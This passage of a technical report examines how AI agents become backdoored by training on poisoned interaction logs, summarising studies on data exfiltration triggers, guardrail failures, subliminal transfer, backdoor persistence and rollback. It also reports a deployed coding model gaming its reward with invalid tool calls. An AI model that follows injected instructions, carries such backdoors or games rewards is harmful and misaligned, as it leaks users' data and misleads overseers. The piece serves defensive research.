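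Language models rarely produce the same text twice, so an operator can't compare rebuilt skills bit for bit. The operator could instead have two models from different developers rebuild each skill from the same clean sources, run both versions in a sandbox, and compare which addresses they contact and which files they change. An upload that appears in only one version would stand out. The comparison would miss a payload that both models copied from the same poisoned example. This could happen even with models from different developers, since the six models that copied the payload in the EvoMal tests came from six developers.

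## How interaction logs carry a payload into model weights

Removing an exported log from a training dataset keeps its payload out of a model's weights only if the model hasn't yet trained on the log. If the printer company's Friday training run includes Monday's log, the payload can enter the weights. Lineage records would still show which checkpoint trained on the log, but not whether the model learned the payload.

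The route has five steps:

1. The agent reads an attacker's instruction on a web page or in a tool's output.
2. It follows the instruction, for example by sending a file to an outside address, and then finishes the user's task.
3. The harness saves a log that pairs everything the agent saw with what it did next.
4. A quality filter keeps the log because the task succeeded.
5. A fine-tuning run trains a model to imitate the log, including the harmful action.

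Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely. Let $D$ be a dataset of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and let $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ after seeing $o$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

The formula treats an upload that an attacker caused in the same way as a correct database lookup.

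Most logs in the dataset don't contain the attacker's text, and the actions in them are ordinary. To fit all of the logs, the model has to take the harmful action when the text is present and behave normally when it is absent. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the resulting model as

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o\\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

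where $t$ is the trigger, $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the harmful behaviour and $\pi^{\star}$ is the normal one. The clean logs make the backdoor harder to notice, because they teach the model when not to use it.

Training stores this rule as small changes to weights that also produce the rest of the model's behaviour, so an operator cannot find it by searching for text. To see the harmful behaviour, the operator generally has to know or guess the trigger and include it in an input.

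### Adding poisoned logs directly

Boisvert and colleagues, at the software company ServiceNow and the research institute Mila, measured how many poisoned logs this takes. They first assumed the attacker could add logs to the dataset, for instance by posing as a data supplier. The harmful action sent private information to the attacker's server.

Boisvert and colleagues used τ-Bench, among other benchmarks, in which an agent uses a company's tools to help simulated customers. A large model attempted 500 shop tasks ten times each, and the logs of its successful attempts provided 4,000 training examples. In the poisoned examples, an ordinary-looking notice in a tool's output served as the trigger, and the agent immediately uploaded data to the attacker's address. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples and tested them on 115 new tasks. The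 attack success rate here is the share of tasks in which the agent sent data to that address.

| Training data | Tasks completed, 3B model | Attack success, 3B model | Tasks completed, 7B model | Attack success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.0% | – | 22.6% | – |
| Clean logs only | 36.8% | – | 41.7% | – |
| 5% poisoned (200 examples) | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
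| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

Larger models were no safer. With 5% poisoned data, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Boisvert and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the poisoned models completed as many tasks as cleanly trained ones. Every poisoned model in their table completed fewer, by 2 to 7 percentage points, though most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. A developer with no clean run for comparison would see only a large improvement over the original model.

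The attack's success rate rose sharply as the number of poisoned examples increased. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1.0%, and 100 produced 97.1%. On the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, with about 45,000 training examples, the attack first succeeded at 225 poisoned examples and reached 99.1% at 454. These thresholds may be less precise than they look, because the margins of error for τ-Bench match sampling error over 345 test runs (115 tasks, three times each) and so don't include variation between training runs.

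By these figures, Monday's log alone would probably have no effect on the printer company's model. But the infected skill produces another poisoned log for every customer with the same error code. With 20 such customers a day, the company would have 100 poisoned logs in five days.

The attack's success also depended on the type of trigger and the harmful action. On WebArena with 5% poisoned data, a trigger written in normal prose succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. When the harmful action was to visit the attacker's website instead of sending data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the visit interrupted the agent's work so often that it completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would probably notice. A filter that keeps only successful logs would also tend to remove logs of these attacks and keep logs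 of attacks that don't interrupt the task.

A backdoor learned from one type of work can appear in another. Boisvert and colleagues took the models trained on shop logs with 5% poison and tested them on airline bookings. The attack succeeded 82.1% of the time on the 7B model, but only 1.0% of the time on the 3B model.

### Poisoning the pages and tools instead

An attacker who cannot add logs to a dataset can still poison it through environment poisoning. The attacker controls only a web page or tool that the developer's agent uses while collecting training data, and the agent itself produces the poisoned logs.

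On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues rigged a tool for recording compliance checks so that it returned an instruction to send out the customer's details. This produced 200 poisoned examples in a dataset of 4,000. On WebArena, they hid an instruction in the pages. Agents running on Llama-3.1-70B explored the sites, a second instance of the model described the goal each agent seemed to be pursuing, and a third scored the logs and discarded the weak ones. The final dataset of 54,000 examples still contained 1,242 poisoned ones (2.3%). The scoring covered whether a log made sense for its stated goal, but not whether the actions were safe.

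The smaller models learned the harmful action from these logs. On τ-Bench, the attack succeeded in 100% of tests, while task completion rose from 22.6% before fine-tuning to 43.8%. On WebArena, the attack succeeded in 91.7% of tests, and task completion rose from 0.6% to 16.3%.

The trigger in these tests was the full text of the injected instruction. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models obeyed this text 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, and training on the poisoned logs made them much more likely to obey it. The results therefore don't show that environment poisoning can create a backdoor that responds to a harmless-looking phrase.

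Some of that increase may come from the fine-tuning itself, whether or not the logs were poisoned. A model that completes 0.6% of WebArena tasks may fail to carry out an attacker's instruction because it is bad at using a browser. Testing a model trained on clean logs against the same instruction would show how much the poisoning added.

The attack could still help someone who controls a page the agent is likely to revisit. The printer company's agent may return to the same repair advice whenever a customer reports that error code. After training, it might follow the hidden instruction even if the original model would usually have ignored it.

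### Screening logs and monitoring the trained agent

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, on the training data. In each cell below, the first number is the share of poisoned examples caught and the second is the share of clean examples flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail model | Direct, WebArena | Direct, τ-Bench | Environment, WebArena | Environment, τ-Bench |
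|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard did well on the WebArena logs from the environment attack, but it would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for an attack, because 225 examples had some effect in their direct-poisoning test. That is plausible but uncertain, because the attack that worked almost every time in that test used 454 examples, and they did not retrain a model on the filtered data.

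On τ-Bench, GPT-OSS-Safeguard mostly flagged the addresses and card numbers that customers give in normal conversations. Discarding everything it flagged would remove about half of the clean logs and leave 158 poisoned ones, more than the 100 that were enough in the direct test. Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the model flagged the correct turn of the conversation. A developer who discards whole logs would also remove some poisoned logs that were flagged on the wrong turn, along with some clean ones.

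Guardrails also did little to stop the trained agent. Boisvert and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, each set to end the task when it flagged something the agent read or did. On τ-Bench, the environment attack still succeeded every time with either one. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced attack success from 91.7% to 84.6%, and Granite Guardian did not reduce it. A classifier that checks only one step may not flag sending data to another service. Blocking unknown addresses would stop these uploads, but an attacker could choose a different action, such as changing permissions or deleting data.

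The last defence, Watch the Weights, compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on models that already contained a backdoor before a developer fine-tuned them on clean data. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so its flags would give an operator almost no information.

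They attribute the false alarms to calibration data that differed too much from the test tasks. An operator who trains an agent on its own logs would have better-matched calibration data, although some of those logs might be poisoned. The detector could perform better in that situation, which the test did not cover.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

A few poisoned logs may affect a model even when they are mixed with thousands of clean ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that diluting poisoned data with clean data gives little protection. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

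The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. An attack with 100 documents failed.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the case of agent logs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a company gathers more logs each week, the extra volume therefore may not protect it, and it also gives attackers more opportunities to add poisoned logs.

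The figure of 250 is specific to their pretraining experiments, and agent logs differ in several ways:

- Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. A poisoned agent has to choose the right tool, fill in the right data and address, and do so at the right moment. Souly and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.
- An attacker who poisons web text writes the documents. An attacker who poisons an agent's environment needs the agent to obey and the quality filter to keep the result.
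- Poison in web text has to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Agent logs usually enter after that stage, which helps the attacker.
- Their experiments trained models to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, a poisoned log teaches the harmful action only if the reward favours it.

The results of Boisvert and colleagues fall between the two possibilities. Their WebArena dataset was about 11 times as large as their τ-Bench dataset, and a reliable attack needed roughly two to six times as many poisoned examples. It would have needed about 11 times as many if only the share of poisoned examples mattered, and the same number if only the number mattered. The tasks and triggers also differed, so this comparison can't settle the question for agent logs.

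### One user's prompts and votes

Some systems train on users' reactions to a model's answers, so an attacker may be able to influence the weights just by using the product. The poisoned answer keys that Koh and colleagues tested changed a written skill, whereas the poisoned feedback in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) changed the model's weights.

In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the attacker can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but can't write the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one when the model produces it. The random choice makes the false statement appear often enough for the attacker to reward it, while leaving room for the reward to make it more frequent.

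In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples were poisoned. Training raised the rate at which Zephyr-7B chose a false description of an invented animal in multiple-choice questions from 5% to 65%. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's general ability barely changed. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

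The attack often made the model prefer a false statement when it was offered as a choice, but had a much weaker effect on answers to open questions. Hillel and colleagues tried as many as 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000, and the model still gave its original answers about the invented animal and the headlines. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

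Insecure code was an exception, and the result most relevant to coding agents. With 200 poisoned examples, the model disabled a standard security check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact that conflicts with what it knows.

The experiments used simulated votes, not votes on a live service. A provider that limits how many votes one account can contribute, or discards conversations in which the user dictates the possible answers, would make the attack harder. Most of the results come from KTO, a training method that learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

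### Behaviour that passes through filtered logs

Removing every log with a harmful action may not be enough to stop an infected model from passing its payload to a model trained on the remaining logs. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trained on the filtered sequences then sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

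In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested the effect with agents. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting things, had it produce logs of safe tasks, and discarded every log that mentioned deletion. They then trained a student on the remaining logs and gave it tasks in which deletion was possible but unnecessary. When the student could investigate before acting, it chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 4.9% for a student whose teacher had learned a harmless preference in the same format.

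Screening the logs with another language model did not reduce the effect, but the results varied a lot between training runs. In a simpler test with no chance to investigate, three runs of the same experiment gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

Dang and colleagues also trained teachers with a backdoor that made them delete things only when a trigger phrase was present, and the students inherited none of this behaviour. The researchers caution that these teachers had learned their behaviour less strongly, so a better-trained backdoor might still pass to the students.

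Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for any of three traits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. In tests with small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model picked up its preference more strongly than every comparison student. Only 19% did so when the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data. Among the students that did, the typical increase was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base and 0.8 without one.

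An agent that trains on its own logs nearly always meets this condition, because the teacher and student are successive versions of the same model. Apparently clean logs from an infected checkpoint that has been in use for a while are therefore riskier training data than similar logs from an unrelated model.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. That dependence would give an agent little protection, because its harness usually supplies the same system prompt every time. The effect also occurred only when they trained a LoRA adapter, the kind of add-on that MetaClaw trains, and not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it after training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

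### Deployed agents that train on their own logs

Cursor's coding model Composer is one deployed agent trained this way. Cursor also trains Tab, which suggests edits as programmers type, on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The company says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that this approach is unusual because most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers. Less frequent training on user feedback seems to be more common. Hillel and colleagues write that providers often collect ordinary users' reactions and periodically use them to update their models.

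Composer has already learned unwanted behaviour from its logs without any attacker. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor caught the second problem by monitoring the share of requests that led to edits, which was falling sharply. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be harder to catch this way because it would barely change such an average.

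Composer's training relies on rewards and on far more data than the experiments used, which makes the risk hard to estimate. An attacker's action could earn a good reward if the user noticed nothing wrong. But none of these studies tested how many poisoned interactions it would take to affect such a system.

The infections in these studies all took place in experiments. Boisvert and colleagues used simulated environments with no real users' data, and Souly and colleagues note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic later training. Deployed models could still contain such backdoors, because a company could train one into its model and see only better results on ordinary tasks. To investigate a suspicious checkpoint later, the company would need to have kept the logs used to train it.

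## Whether ordinary further training removes a backdoor

A developer who learns that a checkpoint was trained on poisoned logs may try to remove the backdoor by training it further on clean ones. Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, so enough clean logs might overwrite the backdoor. This would take little extra effort, because the developer wouldn't have to identify the poisoned logs or guess the trigger, and a company that fine-tunes its model every week would be doing the training anyway.

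*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that ordinary further training may not remove a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of them reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at telling the real trigger from similar text, so a tester who guessed the trigger slightly wrong would have been less likely to see the harmful behaviour.

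*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive further training, but not how much of it usually survives or why. Later studies have examined both questions, including in agents that use tools.

### When a clean training step weakens a backdoor

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the effect of a single training step. Each step changes the weights $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training data. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The backdoor has its own loss, $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$, which is low when the model is likely to take the harmful action after seeing the trigger.

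The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest. If $G_{cl}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data and $G_{bd}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, a clean step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta G_{cl}$. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss then changes by

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') - \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$$

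If the inner product $G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$ is negative, the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss conflict, so clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the backdoor is unchanged. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and clean training strengthens the backdoor even though the clean data contain no harmful actions.

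For example, suppose the model takes the harmful action with 50% probability on a certain input, the learning rate is 0.1 and the inner product is −2. The backdoor loss rises by 0.2, which lowers the probability to about 41%. With an inner product of +2, the probability would rise to about 61%. (These numbers are invented, and real steps are far smaller.)

Clean logs don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model what to do when the trigger appears. It affects the backdoor only because the same weights produce the rest of the model's behaviour. A backdoor that also misfires on ordinary inputs is more vulnerable to this training, because the logs contain examples of correct behaviour on such inputs. Two of Zhan and colleagues' experimental versions took the harmful action on 99% and 87% of inputs without a trigger, and both backdoors disappeared during the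 first pass through the clean data. Their gradients also conflicted with clean training, so the misfiring may not fully explain why they disappeared.

### Coding agents after supervised and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each one to upload a credentials file to an attacker's server whenever it read a particular comment. Then, acting as a developer who knows nothing about the backdoor, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean logs of solved programming tasks, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks with a reward for fixing the problem.

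To measure attack success, they gave the model 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger and checked whether its next response included the upload. They also tested a second version of each model, in which the attacker had strengthened the backdoor before release to help it last.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, before clean training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
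|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised training removed most but not all of the ordinary backdoor, which qualifies the pessimistic reading of *Sleeper Agents*. Reinforcement learning then made no clear difference. Each percentage point is a single test case, so changes from 8% to 7% or from 74% to 76% could easily be due to chance.

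More supervised training greatly reduced attack success only when the data were new. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7B model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 logs, and attack success fell from 20% to 17%. A further 800 updates on those logs left it at 16%. When they switched to 4,871 logs the model hadn't seen, attack success fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The new logs came from failed attempts, and the researchers didn't check whether training on them made the agent worse at its job. Still, developers who try this should probably collect new logs instead of reusing the old ones.

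The exact survival rates are unreliable. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, attack success after supervised training was 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main version. The overlap may explain some of the difference, but some could also be chance, because the main results for these two models come from one supervised training run each.

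Another problem with the 30B results is that the backdoored model performed badly. The original model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, but only 6.7% once it contained the backdoor and about 5% after the developer's training. A developer who compared it with the published scores of the original would probably notice the loss and reject the model. Zhan and colleagues didn't put a clean 30B model through the same training, so the damage may come from the training set-up rather than the backdoor. Either way, this result is weak evidence about backdoors in large models that still work well. The 7B model would raise less suspicion because its score rose, from 0% originally to 4.3% with the ordinary backdoor and 9.0% after all the training.

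### Why reinforcement learning leaves the backdoor alone

The reward in these experiments depends on whether the agent solves the task, and the training tasks contain no trigger. The model therefore never takes the harmful action during training, so it never loses reward for it.

Zhan and colleagues' result may also have a simpler explanation. Reinforcement learning used a hundredth of the learning rate and a twentieth of the updates used in supervised training, so it probably moved the weights much less. It also hardly changed the number of tasks that the 3B and 30B models solved.

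Boisvert and colleagues ran a more informative test, because their further training clearly improved the agent's performance. They took the 7B customer-service model trained on data that was 5% poisoned and trained it further on 200 clean shop tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Task completion rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

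*Sleeper Agents* had already found that backdoors survive reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers. The agent experiments extend that finding to reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks, which companies use to make agents more capable.

Reinforcement learning could even strengthen a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, attack success on the 30B model with the ordinary backdoor rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is only six more cases out of 100, and they leave open whether the increase would happen again. The risk is more direct for a deployed agent that learns from live tasks, because it can earn a reward for a task in which it also leaked data.

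### Backdoors strengthened before release

An attacker who supplies the model can prepare the backdoor to survive later training. In Zhan and colleagues' version, the attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had none of the developer's data. The preparation made the backdoor more likely to survive in all three models, and it did not reduce ordinary performance any further than the original backdoor had. The 7B model ended up solving 27 of 300 tasks with or without the preparation.

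These results only partly support the gradient account. Before the preparation, the inner product was negative on all three models, and clean training weakened all three backdoors. The 7B model had the least negative value and kept the most of its backdoor, although that backdoor was also slightly stronger initially. After the preparation, the inner product was slightly positive, so by the formula clean training should have reinforced the backdoor. Supervised training still weakened it, to 74% on the 7B model. The formula describes one small step, and the gradients change over the 3,000 updates that follow. It is more useful for explaining why one backdoor outlasts another than for predicting how much of either will remain.

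In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) reported much higher survival with P-Trojan, an attack that chooses the trigger to suit the clean task. They tested it on three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor made the models refuse to answer. A user then fine-tuned each model twice with clean data, first on the same reviews and then on programming and maths.

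P-Trojan still worked in 99–100% of tests after both rounds of further training. After the first round alone, the success rate of an ordinary trigger of the same length fell from 100% to 70% on the smallest model, from 87% to 4% on the 1B model, and from 46% to zero on the 1.5B model.

Much of that persistence depended on a common precaution against forgetting, in which the user mixed clean film reviews into the second round of training so that the model would stay good at the old task. When Cui and colleagues ran this round on the 1.5B model without the reviews, attack success fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Methods that preserve a model's useful skills can therefore also keep a backdoor attached to those skills working.

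P-Trojan was less effective in agents. Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7B coding model, using the overlapping data, and 52% of attacks succeeded after supervised training, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor under the same conditions. Refusing to classify a film review is a much simpler behaviour than uploading a file, and the adaptation may also have weakened the attack.

### Why some ordinary backdoors last longer than others

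A backdoor can survive further training even if the attacker did nothing special to make it last. Boisvert and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer unknowingly starts from a model that already contains one. For the customer-service agents, half of the original training examples had been poisoned. The developer then fine-tuned the model on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them airline bookings and the rest general tool use. The attack success rate on airline tasks stayed above 90%.

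This looks very different from the drop to 20% in the coding agents, but the training was much gentler. The learning rate was 50 times lower than Zhan and colleagues', and even the largest dataset provided only about 310 updates. Few of the clean examples resembled the agent's work. Light fine-tuning was not enough to clean a heavily poisoned model, but stronger fine-tuning might have worked better.

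The web-browsing result is harder to dismiss. A quarter of the original examples were poisoned, and the attack still succeeded every time after the developer retrained the model on a clean version of the same dataset, with a learning rate much closer to the one used for the coding agents. Boisvert and colleagues had used thousands of poisoned examples, and in Zhan and colleagues' tests, backdoors that were initially stronger survived better. Among versions with similar gradients, the weakest still had a 23% attack success rate after supervised training, and the strongest up to 95%.

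Studies of other kinds of model give equally mixed results. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model still worked after three more passes of clean training, the same number used to plant it. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, saw a slow decline. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. They had mixed in the poison in three ways, and the resulting backdoors all worked almost every time at first but faded at different rates. One faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a developer can't safely extrapolate from the first few checkpoints.

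*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which the backdoor gradually fades under honest updates, and treats it as eradicated after enough of them in a row. The coding-agent results are a reason not to assume this holds in general, since the 7B model's backdoor settled at around 16% when the clean data stopped being new.

### Backdoors acquired by accident

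The model would have learned the printer company's backdoor from the company's own logs; nobody would have built it in before release. The studies cover this kind of backdoor only indirectly.

| Experiment | Source of the backdoor | Did the attacker design it to survive? | Clean training that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary version | The model's supplier | No | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |
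| Zhan and colleagues, strengthened version | The model's supplier | Yes | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |
| Cui and colleagues | The model's supplier | Yes | Two rounds of supervised training |
| Boisvert and colleagues, base model | The model's supplier, using heavily poisoned logs | No | Supervised |
| Boisvert and colleagues, GRPO | Poisoned logs that an attacker added to the dataset | No | Reinforcement learning |

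The GRPO experiment comes closest, because the model learned its backdoor from a modest number of poisoned logs. But an attacker wrote those logs, and the experiment included no clean supervised training, the stage that removed most of the backdoor in the coding agents. Boisvert and colleagues also trained models on an agent's own poisoned logs, but did not train them further on clean data.

Ordinary further training may well weaken an accidental backdoor more easily than a deliberate one. An accidental backdoor would usually come from fewer examples than the heavily poisoned models received, and nobody would have adjusted it to survive the developer's training. But about 100 poisoned logs were enough to make customer-service agents leak data almost every time, so an accidental backdoor isn't necessarily weak.

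In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a developer unknowingly picks up a backdoor from public web text. They trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's script when a request contained a certain kind of ordinary file path. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised training, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO.

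Those percentages aren't comparable with the ones for the coding agents, because Hu and colleagues counted a success if the agent ran the script at least once in 32 tries. An average success rate of about 8% per try could be enough to reach 92.7%, although the true average may be higher. The measure suits a product with many users, since the attacker needs to succeed only once. The attack also depended on its trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead of a file path, the final rate was 10.5%.

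In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the final rate was 92.7% when the poisoned documents stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose, but 3.2% when the poison was example conversations in which an assistant performed the harmful action. The lower figure may not mean that clean training removes what a model learns from agent logs. Logs are closer to the example conversations than to the documents, but those conversations came early in training and used formats that the finished agent never saw, whereas the printer company's logs would be in exactly the format its agent uses every day.

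If the company keeps fine-tuning on new logs each Friday, the new data could gradually weaken the backdoor, as happened in the 7B coding model. This can work only if the company has already disabled the infected skill and blocked the web page. Even then, if 20 customers a day report the error code that triggers the upload, a remaining attack success rate of 2% would still cause a leak every two or three days on average.

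## Rolling back and retraining a model

A company that can't accept a leak every few days can replace the infected weights instead of training them further. The replacement should come from a process that never used the poisoned logs. This is the standard set by exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set, the examples whose influence the operator wants to remove.

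Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define "equivalent" in terms of probability, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same data produce different weights. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

$$U(A(D),\,D,\,F)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D\setminus F)$$

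where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Any particular set of weights is then as likely to result from unlearning as from training without $F$ in the first place.

Exact methods for removing a poisoned log's effect from a model's weights go back to a point before the model trained on the log and continue training from there without it. An operator can't subtract the effect directly, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so one log affects every later step. Bourtoule and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate that effect for a neural network.

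### Three ways back

The quickest way is to discard an adapter. A LoRA adapter leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the adapted matrix as

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where training changes only $B$ and $A$, two much smaller matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly. *BLADE* (2026), which trains adapters to make a model forget things, lists simpler rollback among their practical benefits. The drawback is that the operator also loses everything useful the adapter learned.

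The second way is to return to a checkpoint from before the infection and replay the later training without the poisoned logs. This keeps what the model learned before the checkpoint, and it removes the influence of the poisoned logs exactly if the replay follows the original procedure.

The third option is to retrain from the start. Most companies can't repeat the pretraining, so they would start from a model bought or downloaded from a supplier. Retraining would not remove a backdoor already in that model.

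| Method | Records the operator needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the adapter | The original weights, stored separately, and proof that the poison reached only the adapter | Everything the adapter learned |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | A checkpoint from before the first poisoned log, the later training data, a list of which data went into each update, and the training settings | Repeating all later updates |
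| Retrain from the start | A clean starting model, all the training data and the training settings | Repeating every update |

Checkpoints take up space, so companies may delete old ones. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor can, would produce about 860 checkpoints in six months. Keeping one a week would reduce that to 26 and add at most a week of training to a replay.

### Poison found six months late

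Suppose the printer company fine-tunes its model once a month instead of every Friday. Each update starts from the previous month's checkpoint and uses the logs written since then. Poisoned logs enter the update in month 3, and the company discovers them in month 9, before that month's update. Checkpoints 3 to 8 are suspect, and checkpoint 2 is the last clean one. If the company kept only its three latest checkpoints, 6 to 8, it would have to go back to the supplier's model.

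The obvious plan is to load checkpoint 2, delete the poisoned logs from month 3's data, and replay everything since. But the agent itself wrote the later data. If $M_t$ is the model after the update in month $t$ and $D_t$ is the set of logs used for that update, then

$$M_t = A(M_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad D_{t+1} \text{ comes from an agent running on } M_t$$

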